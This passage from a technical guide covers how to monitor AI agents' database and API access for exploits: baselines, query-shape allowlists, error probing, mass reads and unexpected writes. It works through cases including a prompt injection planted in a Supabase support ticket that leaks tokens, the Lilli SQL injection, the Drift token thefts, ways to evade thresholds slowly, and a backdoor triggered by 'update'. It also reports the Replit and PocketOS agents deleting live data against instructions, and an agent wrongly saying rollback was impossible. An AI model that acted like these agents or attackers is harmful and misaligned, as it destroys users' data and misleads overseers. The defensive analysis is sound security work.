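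The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) avoid this. The median of the ten sessions is 2. To get the MAD, take each session's distance from the median, ignoring whether it is above or below, and find the median of those distances. The distances are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 10 and 298, so the MAD is 1. The score for a session that read x customers is:

score = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

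The factor 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. The exploit scores 201, and the session with 12 customers scores 6.7.

Counts like these don't follow a bell curve, because they can't fall below zero but can rise a long way. If the MAD for all 2,000 sessions is also 1, a common cutoff of 3.5 would flag any session with eight or more customers, which includes most duplicate-account checks. The retailer could use the quantile to flag sessions and the score to decide which to investigate first.

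The score fails when more than half of the past values are identical. For example, most sessions have no failed calls, so the median and the MAD are both zero and the formula divides by zero. For such measures, the retailer can record how often each value occurs.

Higher quantiles take more data to estimate reliably. A day of the support agent's work contains 20 sessions above the 99th percentile but only two above the 99.9th, so one unusual session could move the higher threshold a lot.

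### Why the agent keeps writing new queries

Tables, columns and query shapes are categories rather than quantities, so a simple rule is to flag any that the agent has never used. This works well for a conventional program. If its programmers wrote 40 queries, the same 40 shapes will keep appearing, and a new one is a strong sign that something has changed.

A language model that writes its own SQL composes each query afresh. These three queries could all answer a customer who asks where her parcel is:

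- `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?`
- `SELECT o.status FROM orders AS o WHERE o.id = ?`
- `SELECT status, delivery_note FROM orders WHERE id = ? LIMIT ?`

An agent's queries can differ in shape even after their literal values are removed. The model may join tables in a different order, add a column that might help, or look up three orders in one query. The wording of the customer's question, the earlier conversation and randomness in text generation can all affect the query it writes.

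The Good–Turing estimate predicts how many alarms the rule will raise. Alan Turing developed the idea during wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of a new shape ≈ (number of shapes seen exactly once) / (total number of calls)

This is because a call removed at random from the log leaves no others of its shape behind when that shape occurred exactly once. The share of such calls is therefore a good guide to how likely the next call is to have a new shape.

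Suppose the retailer logs 10,000 queries, about one day's work if each of the five calls in a session is a query, and finds 150 shapes that appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next query has a new shape is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. If the list of known shapes stays fixed, a rule that flags every shape not on it would raise about 150 alarms in the next 10,000 queries, affecting up to 7.5% of sessions. Adding each new shape to the list lowers the rate, but perhaps slowly. If 600 shapes had appeared only once after 100,000 queries, the rate would still be 0.6%, or 60 alarms a day.

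This is a problem for training a SQL allowlist, because Oracle advises administrators to stop the learning phase when no new statements are arriving. For a program with 40 fixed queries, the number of query shapes seen only once falls to zero and the administrator can stop. For the support agent, new statements might never stop arriving. Oracle says allowlists are usually unsuitable for people who write ad hoc queries, because their SQL can vary each time, and recommends restricting only where they connect from. The support agent uses an application account but writes queries as those people do, so the same advice probably applies, and restricting where it connects from would still help against a stolen password.

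The rule also misses exploits. The query in session 1174 has the shape `SELECT name, email, address FROM customers LIMIT ?`. If the agent had ever fetched five customers this way, neither the read of 300 customers nor a query for a neighbour's address would count as new.

The retailer can reduce the alarms by recording less detail. At the fine level used by Kamra and colleagues, the first two parcel queries above become identical, because they read the same column of the same table and choose rows by the same column. If only five combinations of tables and columns had appeared once in the 10,000 calls, the retailer would expect five alarms a day instead of 150. Those alarms would also be easier to interpret, since an investigator learns more from a first read of dates of birth than from a new way of writing an order lookup. In one of Kamra and colleagues' synthetic tests, the coarser medium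 level produced fewer errors than the fine level when users spread their queries more evenly.

The estimate assumes that future calls come from the same mix as past ones. It does not predict what happens when the retailer adds a table or changes the model, or how many new shapes are exploits.

### New agents

A new agent has no past sessions. The retailer needs about 300 sessions to have a 95% chance that at least one lies above the true 99th percentile. The support agent reaches that number in under four hours, but the retailer can learn little about weekend access from four hours on a Tuesday. An agent with ten sessions a day takes a month to reach 300.

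Until then, the retailer can set limits by hand. An order question normally concerns a buyer and a recipient, so a limit of five customers is reasonable without any data. The retailer can also run the agent on test tickets and record what it does. Oracle suggests something similar for SQL Firewall, where administrators can build an allow-list in a controlled environment, test it and export it to the live database. Test tickets are usually tidier than real ones, so the first limits will probably cause too many alarms.

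Reusing a detector built for another agent is riskier. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five commercial models. None did better than chance at ranking hijacked sessions above harmless ones, with scores between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. One of the same designs scored 0.996 when the researchers both trained and tested it on AgentDojo.

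The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so this test can't show which difference made the detectors perform worse. The researchers therefore ran another test within AgentDrift, hiding the names of some tools. When fewer than about half of the calls used a familiar tool, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so the detector that did best on familiar tools did worse than others on unfamiliar ones. This happened because unknown tools produced inputs that the detectors had never learned to handle. Hiding tool names at random during training largely fixed the problem.

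These detectors were trained on labelled attacks, so the results apply only indirectly to a baseline built from normal sessions. Still, the thresholds that Abbasi and colleagues fixed on the training data also failed when the tools or the field of work changed. If the retailer starts its returns agent with the support agent's baseline, it should replace the thresholds as soon as the returns agent has run enough sessions.

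### Model upgrades

A new model can suddenly change an agent's behavior. Suppose an upgraded support agent starts checking other recent deliveries to the same street whenever a parcel is missing, and the share of sessions that read more than 12 customers' records rises from 1% to 4%. The retailer would then have 80 flagged sessions a day instead of 20, even without an attack. The new model might also write SQL in a different style, so that many of its queries have shapes that aren't on the list.

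Other changes can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues list model drift among 14 categories of threat to monitor. They trace it to changes in what users ask, updates made while the system is running, and altered search indexes and settings. The retailer should therefore record a version number for the agent's standing instructions and list of tools, as well as for the model. If it rents the model from a vendor, it should also ask for notice of updates.

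Before an upgrade, the retailer can replay a sample of old requests through both versions, using a copy of the database, and compare the results. It can then give the new version 5% of live sessions, while the old version continues under its own baseline. If that 5% is 100 sessions a day, the retailer would have the 300 it needs to estimate a rough 99th percentile after three days.

If a change in access affects many unrelated customers and appears only in the new version, the upgrade is the likely cause. An exploit would more often show up in a few sessions with something in common, such as the same order note. But staff who expect strange results after an upgrade may dismiss a real attack, and the new model may be easier to hijack than the old one. The retailer should check what the extra reads are for before it raises the alert threshold.

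### Seasonal work and gradual change

The retailer's agent will be busier in December and handle more returns in January. Daily totals follow the season closely, so the retailer should compare them with totals from the same weekday and, if it has the data, the same weeks of the previous year. Measures per session change less, since each session could still involve two people's records even if twice as many customers write in December.

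The usual way to keep up with gradual change is to recalculate the baseline over a moving window, such as the last 30 days. However, *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in security logs, explains that statistical baselines catch abrupt changes well but can lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists, because it becomes part of the baseline.

The retailer can limit this by keeping an older baseline alongside the moving one. If the 99th percentile for order questions rose from four customers in March to nine in September, no single day may have looked unusual, but someone should find out why the figure more than doubled.

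### Past data that already contains an exploit

A baseline built from past sessions treats whatever happened in them as normal, including any exploits. Kamra and colleagues assumed their training data contained no intrusions. They mention that the standard precaution is to remove outliers first, which often improves accuracy but may miss some malicious queries and remove some legitimate ones.

Exploits in the baseline data distort some statistics more than others. The median stays close to its true value until nearly half of the sessions are exploits, but exploits that make up only 1% of sessions can determine a threshold set at the 99th percentile.

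Suppose an attacker runs 30 sessions a day, each reading 40 customers' records, and the retailer recalculates its threshold over a 30-day window of 60,000 sessions. Within about three weeks, the window would contain 600 of these sessions, or 1%. The threshold would rise from 12 to about 40, and the attacker's sessions would no longer exceed it. The retailer could notice the extra alarms during those three weeks, but only if someone was investigating them.

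If the retailer left every flagged session out of the window, each recalculation would discard the busiest harmless sessions, so the threshold would keep falling and alarms would increase. The retailer should instead leave out only the sessions that staff have confirmed as exploits and keep those they have found harmless. A fixed upper limit, such as 50 customers in any session, also prevents the threshold from rising too far.

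Learned allowlists need the same care. SQL Firewall lets administrators add statements to the list directly from the violation log, which is convenient after an application update. An administrator who clears a long log by approving everything in it would also approve any statement an attacker had run.

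## Failed calls, probing and mass reads

An attacker who wants data from an unfamiliar system has to find out what it contains and which requests it accepts. Some early requests will probably fail, and others will return only table names or row counts. Both kinds of request can appear in the logs before the attacker has taken any data, although ordinary agents make them too.

### What an attacker learns from errors

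If one of the retailer's customers tries to make the support agent fetch other people's data, her attempts could leave several kinds of trace in the call records.

| Event | Example | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Permission refusal | `permission denied for table payroll` | The table exists, but the agent's account can't read it |
| Missing table or column | `column "birth_date" does not exist` | Her guess at the name was wrong |
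| Syntax error | `syntax error at or near "'"` | Text she typed may be reaching the query unprotected |
| Reading the structure | `SELECT table_name FROM information_schema.tables` | The names of the tables the account can use |

The last example is a successful call. `information_schema` is a built-in part of many databases that lists their tables and columns. The customer learns from these events only if the agent passes on what the call returned, but the call records contain the events either way.

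In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Amit (2026) uses a fictional travel agent called Varda to illustrate the repeated attempts that David C expects attackers to need. To get a free flight, the attacker must know the rule that allows a booking, the names and inputs of the booking and payment tools, and what a successful payment looks like. The attacker learns the rule by asking for borderline actions and reading how the agent words its refusals. Amit works for Akamai, which sells security products, and his example doesn't measure how often the method works.

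Much of the probing by Varda's attacker happens in the conversation. If an agent declines a request without calling a tool, no failed call appears in any log. The retailer should therefore also count refusals in the agent's replies, which only the host records. An attacker who already knows the system may not need to probe. Wang and colleagues' attacks on data agents relied on such knowledge, so their success rates don't show how often errors would have exposed an attacker who had to guess.

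### How often harmless queries fail

Agents that write SQL also make mistakes, and many read the error message and try again. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) measured this in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a database of Chicago crime records. They asked 96 questions five times under each of four prompts. With a one-sentence prompt, 33% of the simpler agent's queries failed, mostly because the model left out the quotation marks around upper-case column names. With prompts that explained this and other rules, an average of 1.5% failed.

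This difference would greatly change how many false alarms the retailer gets. Suppose each of its 2,000 daily sessions contains five queries, and the retailer flags any session with more than two failures. If queries failed independently, it would flag about one harmless session a fortnight at a 1.5% failure rate and about 410 a day at 33%. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a table may repeat the mistake, so the retailer should expect more than one false alarm a fortnight even with the better prompt.

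Rao and colleagues' second agent checked each query with `EXPLAIN`, which makes PostgreSQL plan a query without running it. If the check failed, the agent passed the error back to the model, allowing at most three attempts in total. The retries repaired all 160 queries that failed the first check. A company that logs only executed queries would miss those failures, so it should also log failed checks.

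Larger systems show a similar pattern. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the model's errors were timeouts, and self-correction removed all the others except one reference to an undefined column. In *LitE-SQL* (2025), missing-column errors were the most common at first and fell substantially after correction.

Reading the database's structure is also normal for some agents. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, had OpenAI's o3 model attempt each of 22 tasks twice. Each task required data from two databases, and the model ran an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. More than half of these were exploratory, with 3.44 exploring tables and 3.56 exploring particular columns. Hints, such as which column held the relevant information, reduced the total to 10.38 but didn't stop the exploring.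 *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes the same behaviour in an agent that looks for late deliveries by searching for table names containing "delivery" or "delay". Each of these small queries may touch tables or columns that the agent has not used before.

An alarm for structure reads would therefore be little use on an analyst's agent with hundreds of tables. The support agent has only two, and the retailer can put their definitions in the prompt. If the model still queries `information_schema`, someone should find out why.

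### Telling probing from repair

The type of error can help decide which failed calls to investigate. Rewriting a query can fix a misspelled column but can't get past a permission refusal. An agent told it has access to two tables also has little reason to request a third. So the retailer could investigate every refusal on a sensitive table, and missing-column errors only when they accumulate.

The next check is what changes between attempts. An agent repairing a query usually keeps the same aim. It might ask for `order_status`, get an error and ask for `status` from the same table. Someone guessing at the contents of a database changes the target, perhaps trying `payroll`, `salaries` and `employees` in turn. Errors that continue after three attempts are also worth investigating, because agents in the studies above corrected themselves quickly.

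These checks have to cover more than one session, since an attacker can open a new ticket after each failure. Suppose a customer opens eight tickets in an afternoon and each produces one refusal. No session has more than two failures, but counting failures by requesting user would reveal all eight. The retailer should also count by acting identity, in case the attacker has several customer accounts.

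A self-correcting agent can also refine an attack for someone else. Suppose planted text tells an analyst's agent to collect staff salaries. The agent tries a table called `salaries`, gets an error, reads the database's structure, finds `payroll` and succeeds. A single error followed by a success looks the same as a harmless repair, so to detect the attack the retailer would have to notice that the analyst hadn't asked about salaries. None of these text-to-SQL studies included attackers, so they show how often harmless agents fail but not how well any of these checks would distinguish harmless agents from attackers.

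Timeouts are ambiguous too. A clumsy join can time out, but so can a first attempt to copy a whole table.

### The attack on McKinsey's Lilli

A case from March 2026 shows how much an intruder might learn from error messages. Lilli is an internal AI platform that McKinsey's consultants use to search documents and ask questions. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published by CodeWall on 9 March, claims that CodeWall's AI agent got into Lilli's production database within two hours. The agent started from outside with no credentials. It attacked the software around Lilli by SQL injection and did not need to mislead Lilli's model.

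According to CodeWall, the intruding agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints, the addresses where an API accepts requests. Twenty-two required no authentication, and one of these saved users' searches to the database. The requests used JSON, a text format that pairs each field name, or key, with a value. A request might contain `{"query": "steel tariffs"}`, which the program could turn into this command:

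`INSERT INTO searches (query) VALUES (?)`

The program parameterised the value but pasted the key straight into the SQL, so only the key could change the command. If someone sent `colour` instead of `query`, the database might return a "column does not exist" error for `colour`, and a longer key could contain SQL of its own. This command is invented, because CodeWall has not published the real ones. CodeWall says that the error messages repeated the keys word for word and that the agent then made fifteen blind attempts. Each error revealed a little more about the query until live data came back.

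If this account is right, the attack should have been easier to detect than probing through an agent that writes its own SQL. A programmer had written the query behind the endpoint, so normal use should have produced almost no SQL errors. An alarm after five errors would have gone off when the intruder still had about ten attempts to make. Someone would also have had to respond quickly, since CodeWall says the whole attack took under two hours. Neither CodeWall nor McKinsey has published the logs, so outsiders can't tell whether the errors were logged or whether they set off an alarm.

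CodeWall says the database contained 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, finds the vulnerability credible but the scale unproven. CodeWall published no attack code, hashes or screenshots, and its figures could be counts of records the agent retrieved or row counts it inferred. He objects that CodeWall blurs the difference between being able to reach data, accessing it and taking it. He also questions the two-hour claim, because blind SQL injection is typically slow.

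D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, likewise writes that the public record doesn't independently prove every row count or step, but he considers the sequence of ordinary software faults well supported. McKinsey acknowledged the problems and fixed them. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports the firm's statement that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. Both companies have an interest in how the case looks, since CodeWall sells automated attack testing and McKinsey has clients to reassure.

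The attack depended on detailed error messages, so a company should log the full error and show outsiders only a general one. This is harder with a self-correcting agent because the model needs the details to fix its query. The host can give the model the full error and check that the reply to the customer doesn't repeat it.

### What makes a read a mass read

A mass read covers unusually many people, rows, bytes or tables for the agent's work, whether in one call or several. A read can be large by one of these measures and small by another, as some invented examples from the retailer show.

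| Activity | Calls | Distinct people | Rows | Data returned | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer read in session 1174 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 27 KB | 1 |
| A business customer's order history | 1 | 1 | 900 | 180 KB | 1 |
| An agent stuck re-reading one order | 200 | 1 | 200 | 40 KB | 1 |
| An export of one day's support tickets | 1 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 4 MB | 1 |
| An analyst's agent sampling 40 tables | 40 | Up to 200 | 200 | 40 KB | 40 |

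A monitor that counted only calls would rank the stuck agent as the most suspicious, even though it keeps reading the same order. It would rank the ticket export no higher than the order history, because a query counts as one call whether it returns a single row or a whole table. Limits on calls per minute have the same weakness, because they slow down someone who guesses order numbers one at a time but not someone who can run a single large query.

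The number of distinct people whose records were returned is usually the best measure of harm to customers. The retailer has to combine the results of all the calls before counting, because thirty calls that each return ten customers' records could cover anywhere from ten to 300 people. An attacker can also read a table in pages, asking for rows 1 to 100 and then 101 to 200, so that each query looks small.

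Other measures cover what a count of people would miss. The byte count rises when an agent reads long free text, such as support tickets, where customers sometimes paste passwords. Reading many tables can mean that someone is exploring the database or assembling a fuller picture of a few people. For data that isn't about people, such as source code or supplier prices, the retailer would have to rely on counts of rows, bytes and tables.

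### Adding up small excesses

A limit on each session won't stop an attacker who reads slightly more than usual every time. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, addresses this by adding up the excess across sessions. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for monitoring industrial production.

Suppose an analyst's sessions with the retailer's internal agent normally read three customers' records on average. The retailer allows one extra record per session for ordinary variation and keeps a running total for each analyst's account, starting at zero:

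new total = max(0, old total + records read − 3 − 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 50. A session with nine records adds five to the total, and one with two records subtracts two. The total can't fall below zero, because otherwise a quiet month would lower it so far that an attacker could later read many more records before the alarm.

If someone takes over the account and its sessions now average nine records, the total rises by an average of five each time. It should therefore reach 50 in about ten sessions. Here is one such series:

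| Session | Records read | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 15 |
| 4 | 8 | 19 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 7 | 12 | 38 |
| 8 | 6 | 40 |
| 9 | 8 | 44 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |

The alarm goes off on the tenth session, although a rule that flags sessions with more than 12 records would have missed all ten. By then the account has read 90 records. More generally:

sessions before the alarm ≈ 50 / (average records per session − 4)

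A slower attacker can take more data before the alarm. At an average of five records per session, the test takes about 50 sessions to raise the alarm, and the account reads about 250 records in that time. At an average of four or fewer, the test's total has no steady upward trend, so the attacker may never trigger the alarm.

Lowering the alarm level catches slow theft sooner but causes more false alarms. The retailer can estimate how many by running the test on past sessions. A single harmless session with 54 records would take the total from zero to 50. To reserve the test for slow theft, the retailer could cap the amount any one session adds at 15 and use a separate limit to catch large sessions. The total would then take at least four sessions to reach 50.

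The test can also fail if the retailer applies it to each session separately. An attacker who reads one record in each of 100 sessions keeps the running total at zero, so the retailer also needs a daily count for each account.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies by using the access of Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. Each connection used an OAuth token that gave Drift access to the company's Salesforce data.

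The attackers stole the tokens and called Salesforce directly, without going through the agent's model. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Drift's conversation logs would therefore have been the wrong place to look for the theft. A Google analyst in The Record's *Salesloft*, a September 2025 news report, puts the number of victims at 700 or more. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, puts it at more than 700 organisations.

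*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what the attackers queried between 8 and 18 August. The attackers counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce data, and requested details of 20 active users and up to 10,000 cases at a time. They then searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft published two more sample queries, one that read the text of up to 2,000 cases and one that looked for cases matching a pattern.

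Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of what happened in its own Salesforce system.

| August 2025, UTC | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in and listed every type of object |
| 13th, 19:33 | Listed them again, read the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 | Counted accounts, contacts and users |
| 14th, 11:09 | Checked that this was a live system, read some users' details and looked up the API's limits |
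| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Counted them again and copied their text in one bulk job |
| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the job |

Failed calls would have given little warning here. The only failure in Cloudflare's timeline came on 9 August, when the attacker tested a Cloudflare customer's token against Cloudflare's own API and found it invalid. Someone watching Salesforce for errors would not have seen that failure. The stolen Drift token was valid, and the attacker got the object names from Salesforce.

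The structure reads gave much earlier warning. The first listing came about 21 hours before the first broad query on support cases and four and a half days before the bulk job. An alarm triggered by the size of the bulk job would have left a person almost no time to respond, since the job ran for 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Call counts would also have been a poor signal, because the attacker spread a modest number of queries over several days and took most of the data in one job.

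Larsen and colleagues report that deleting query jobs left the logs intact. They advise companies to check Salesforce's event logs, including the `UniqueQuery` events that record executed queries, and to review logins by the Drift application. Cloudflare rebuilt its timeline from the logs that remained.

The public accounts don't explain what first exposed the theft. In its first notice, Salesloft said only that it had detected a security issue in Drift and revoked the connections to Salesforce. Google dates the revocation to 20 August. Cloudflare learned of the theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft reported unusual activity related to Drift on 23 August, six days after the bulk job.

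A simpler check might have worked sooner. Salesloft says all Drift traffic should come from a known set of internet addresses and that customers should treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. The address used for Cloudflare's first intrusion is on Salesloft's list of malicious ones. A company that had the list of legitimate addresses and compared each login with it could have detected the theft on 12 August, before the broad query, without any statistics. But the check would not have caught an attacker who sent the queries from Drift's own servers.

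### Exports, reports and loops

Most of the calls in Cloudflare's timeline also have harmless uses. A new integration may list every type of object so that an administrator can choose which to copy. A careful engineer counts the records before an export, and some export programs delete finished jobs to tidy up. Salesforce provides its bulk interface for moving large amounts of data. The calls warranted an alarm because they combined an unfamiliar address, an account belonging to a website chat agent and an export of support cases.

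A genuine export should have an owner, a schedule and a known destination. If the retailer copies its order table to an analytics system every night at 02:00, an investigator can check the job's configuration and where the data went. The same read at 15:00, or with output going to a support ticket, would need an explanation. Matching the schedule is only weak evidence that a read is genuine, because an attacker who knows the schedule can steal data at the same time.

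Reports are harder to judge because the number of rows they return depends on how the agent writes the query. Asked for total sales by region, one agent might have the database add up the figures and return ten rows. Another might fetch 50,000 orders and add them up in Python, copying far more customer data than it needs. The retailer should correct the second query even if nobody has exploited the agent.

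An agent stuck in a loop makes many calls but gets little new data. *THOR* (2025) describes a text-to-SQL system that tries again after an error, an empty result or a low quality rating, with a fixed limit on retries to prevent endless loops. When Liu and colleagues had a model make 50 independent attempts at the same problem, distinct pieces of query plans often made up less than 10–20% of the total. Counting the distinct people in the returned records helps separate loops from mass reads, because the count stops rising when an agent repeats the same query but keeps growing when someone reads through a table.

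The retailer can make all these cases easier to tell apart by running its exports and large reports under a different account from the support agent's. The limit on `support_svc` can then stay at 50 customers per session, because the nightly export won't need an exception, which an attacker could use to avoid detection.

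## Unexpected writes

A mass read exposes data but leaves the original intact, while a write can delete records, give an attacker a permanent account or copy a password to a page the attacker can read. Restoring a backup repairs some of this damage, but it can't take back an email or a password that an outsider has already seen.

Writes are also rarer than reads for agents that mostly answer questions, so a company can examine them more closely. The retailer's support agent makes about 8,000 reads and 2,000 writes a day. Coding agents write far more. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 public MCP tools and estimated their use from downloads. The share of use from tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, and a download doesn't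 show how often an agent calls a tool.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's model Claude judged which calls were irreversible, with little information about the customers' wider systems.

### Five classes of write

| Class | Evidence in the logs | Rule | Harmless action that looks the same |
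|---|---|---|---|
| Any write by an agent meant only to read | `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE` under the agent's account | Flag every one | An analyst's agent saves intermediate results in a temporary table |
| Update or deletion with no limiting condition | No `WHERE` clause, or a row count close to the size of the table | Flag either | A job fills in a new column for every customer |
| Change to tables, accounts or permissions | `ALTER`, `DROP`, `CREATE USER` or `GRANT` | Flag any that doesn't match a planned software release | An engineer makes an urgent repair |
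| Write to a stored prompt or the agent's memory | A changed prompt or a new memory entry | Flag prompt changes outside a release, and memory entries that affect other customers | An employee corrects the returns policy in the prompt |
| Private data written where an outsider can read it | A new ticket message, comment or public file, with its text | Flag passwords, access tokens and other customers' details | The agent tells a customer which neighbour accepted her parcel |

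The rule for read-only agents is still needed when a tool is set to read-only, because the setting can be bypassed. Datadog Security Labs found a vulnerability in Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, now archived, that allowed arbitrary SQL even though the server was supposed to be read-only. A company should therefore also remove write permission from the database account. The database would then refuse attempted writes, so the rule should cover failed writes too.

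A monitor can easily spot a `DELETE` with no `WHERE` clause from the query text, but `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0` has a `WHERE` clause and may still delete every order. The monitor can catch this by checking how many rows the query deleted. `DROP TABLE` removes a whole table and usually reports no row count, so the monitor has to recognise that command by name.

Changes to accounts and permissions can outlast the original attack. If an attacker gets an agent to create a new database account, that account will still work after staff delete the planted text and change the agent's password. The support agent never needs to create accounts, so the retailer can investigate every attempt to create one.

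A changed prompt can also outlast the attack. CodeWall says Lilli's prompts were in the same database as its user data, so an intruder with write access might have changed the answers every consultant received. Later sessions would contain the altered standing instructions but no planted text from a customer. The host can detect the change by hashing the instructions at the start of each session and comparing the result with the hash of the approved version. Memory is harder to protect this way because the agent adds to it during normal work, for example by noting that a customer prefers to be contacted by email.

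### Counting the rows changed

Suppose the retailer keeps ticket messages in a table called `ticket_messages`, and the support agent's reply tool adds one row for each reply. Over the past month, the agent has made 60,000 writes, and each changed exactly one row. The median absolute deviation is therefore zero, so the retailer needs a fixed rule instead of a score:

flag any write that is not an `INSERT` into `ticket_messages`, or that changes more than one row

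The table applies this rule to some invented writes and to the reply in session 1174, which sent 300 customers' details to a stranger's ticket.

| Write | Rows changed per statement | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to one customer | 1 | No |
| `UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'` | 480,000 | Yes |
| `DROP TABLE orders` | None reported | Yes |
| The same apology added to 150 tickets after a warehouse fire | 150 | Yes |
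| 500 unwanted messages, added one at a time | 1 | No |
| The reply in session 1174 | 1 | No |

The alert about the apology is a false alarm, which the retailer can avoid by sending bulk notices from a separate account. To catch the 500 messages, the retailer can add up the rows changed in each session and flag any total above five.

Missing session 1174 is more serious, because 300 customers' details fit in a single row. A limit on message length would help, because a reply of about 27 kilobytes stands out if replies are normally shorter than 2 kilobytes. Splitting the data across many short replies would avoid the length limit but raise the session's row count.

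Row counts can also understate a deletion. Some databases are set up to delete a customer's orders automatically when someone deletes the customer's record. The database typically reports one changed row, even if it also deleted 900 orders.

### Secrets copied into a support ticket

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how an agent could leak a company's secrets by adding one message to a support ticket. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes their account. A developer connects the coding assistant Cursor to a database on Supabase, a platform for building apps, and asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. An attacker has filed a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them, reads a private table of access tokens and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read. The assistant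 can read the tokens because it uses an account exempt from row-level security, the database rules that limit which rows each user can see.

The database log would contain a read of the tickets, a read of the tokens and an insert of one row. This is a read-then-send pattern, but the insert is suspicious even without the reads, because the developer only asked for a list. If the developer had asked the assistant to answer the tickets, a harmless session would contain a similar insert, and the monitor would have to check the inserted message for tokens.

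Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledges that this setup can leak data but says that no customer had reported such a leak. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands in the results, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the assistant from writing to the ticket. Willison still considers the risk enormous in that mode. Supabase agrees that prompt injection remains the main concern, since planted text can still make a model include personal data in its output. The company advises developers to keep agents away from production data.

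### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted database records in error, but the deletion may have left log entries much like those of an attack. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. According to SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after some queries returned no results. It deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had given it eleven warnings in capital letters during a code freeze. He hadn't realised that the development and live versions of the app shared one database.

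Neither SaaStr nor Fortune (2025) reproduces the database log, but it would presumably show a known account running destructive commands that its permissions allowed and nobody had requested. An attacker who planted an instruction to delete the same records could leave identical entries. The two incidents would differ in what the agent had read beforehand, which for Lemkin's agent included empty query results but no planted instructions.

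The agent's explanation is poor evidence. According to Fortune, when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he recovered the data anyway. A model generates an explanation the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be wrong about both the cause and the damage.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones. According to its current documentation, changes made in the editor after an app is published don't directly modify the app's live data. This separation also makes monitoring easier, because any write to the live database by a development agent is anomalous.

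The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 would have been harder to find in a database log. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes a Cursor agent doing a routine task in a staging (test) environment. After a credential mismatch, the agent deleted the storage volume with one API call to the hosting company Railway. PocketOS and its customers, mostly car rental businesses, faced 30 hours of disruption.

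TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway's API required no confirmation. The agent used no SQL, so a rule that looked for `DELETE` statements would have missed the deletion. Companies therefore need rules for writes to hosting APIs as well as databases. An alert after the call would have come too late to prevent this loss.

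### Finding deletions hidden in generated SQL

An agent can also make a harmful write alongside one that the user requested. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a method for finding such writes when a backdoor causes them. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the paper's database tests, the word "update" triggered the backdoor, which made the agent delete rows from the table it was updating.

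In one example, a user asks the agent to set the salaries of full-time sales staff to 50,000. The agent's written plan includes only the update, but its SQL contains the correct `UPDATE` followed by a `DELETE` with the same conditions, which removes every employee whose salary it just changed.

At each step, ReAgent prompts the agent's own model to check whether the SQL matches the plan, and in this example the model flags the deletion. When the agent has finished, ReAgent has the model infer the user's instruction from the agent's work and compares it with the real one. Here the inferred instruction includes deleting the employees, which the user never requested. An attacker could train the model to mention the deletion in its plan, so that the plan and the SQL agree, but the deletion should then appear in the inferred instruction.

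| Model | Attacks missed, deletion only in the SQL | Attacks missed, deletion also in the plan | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2% | 4% | 8–10% |
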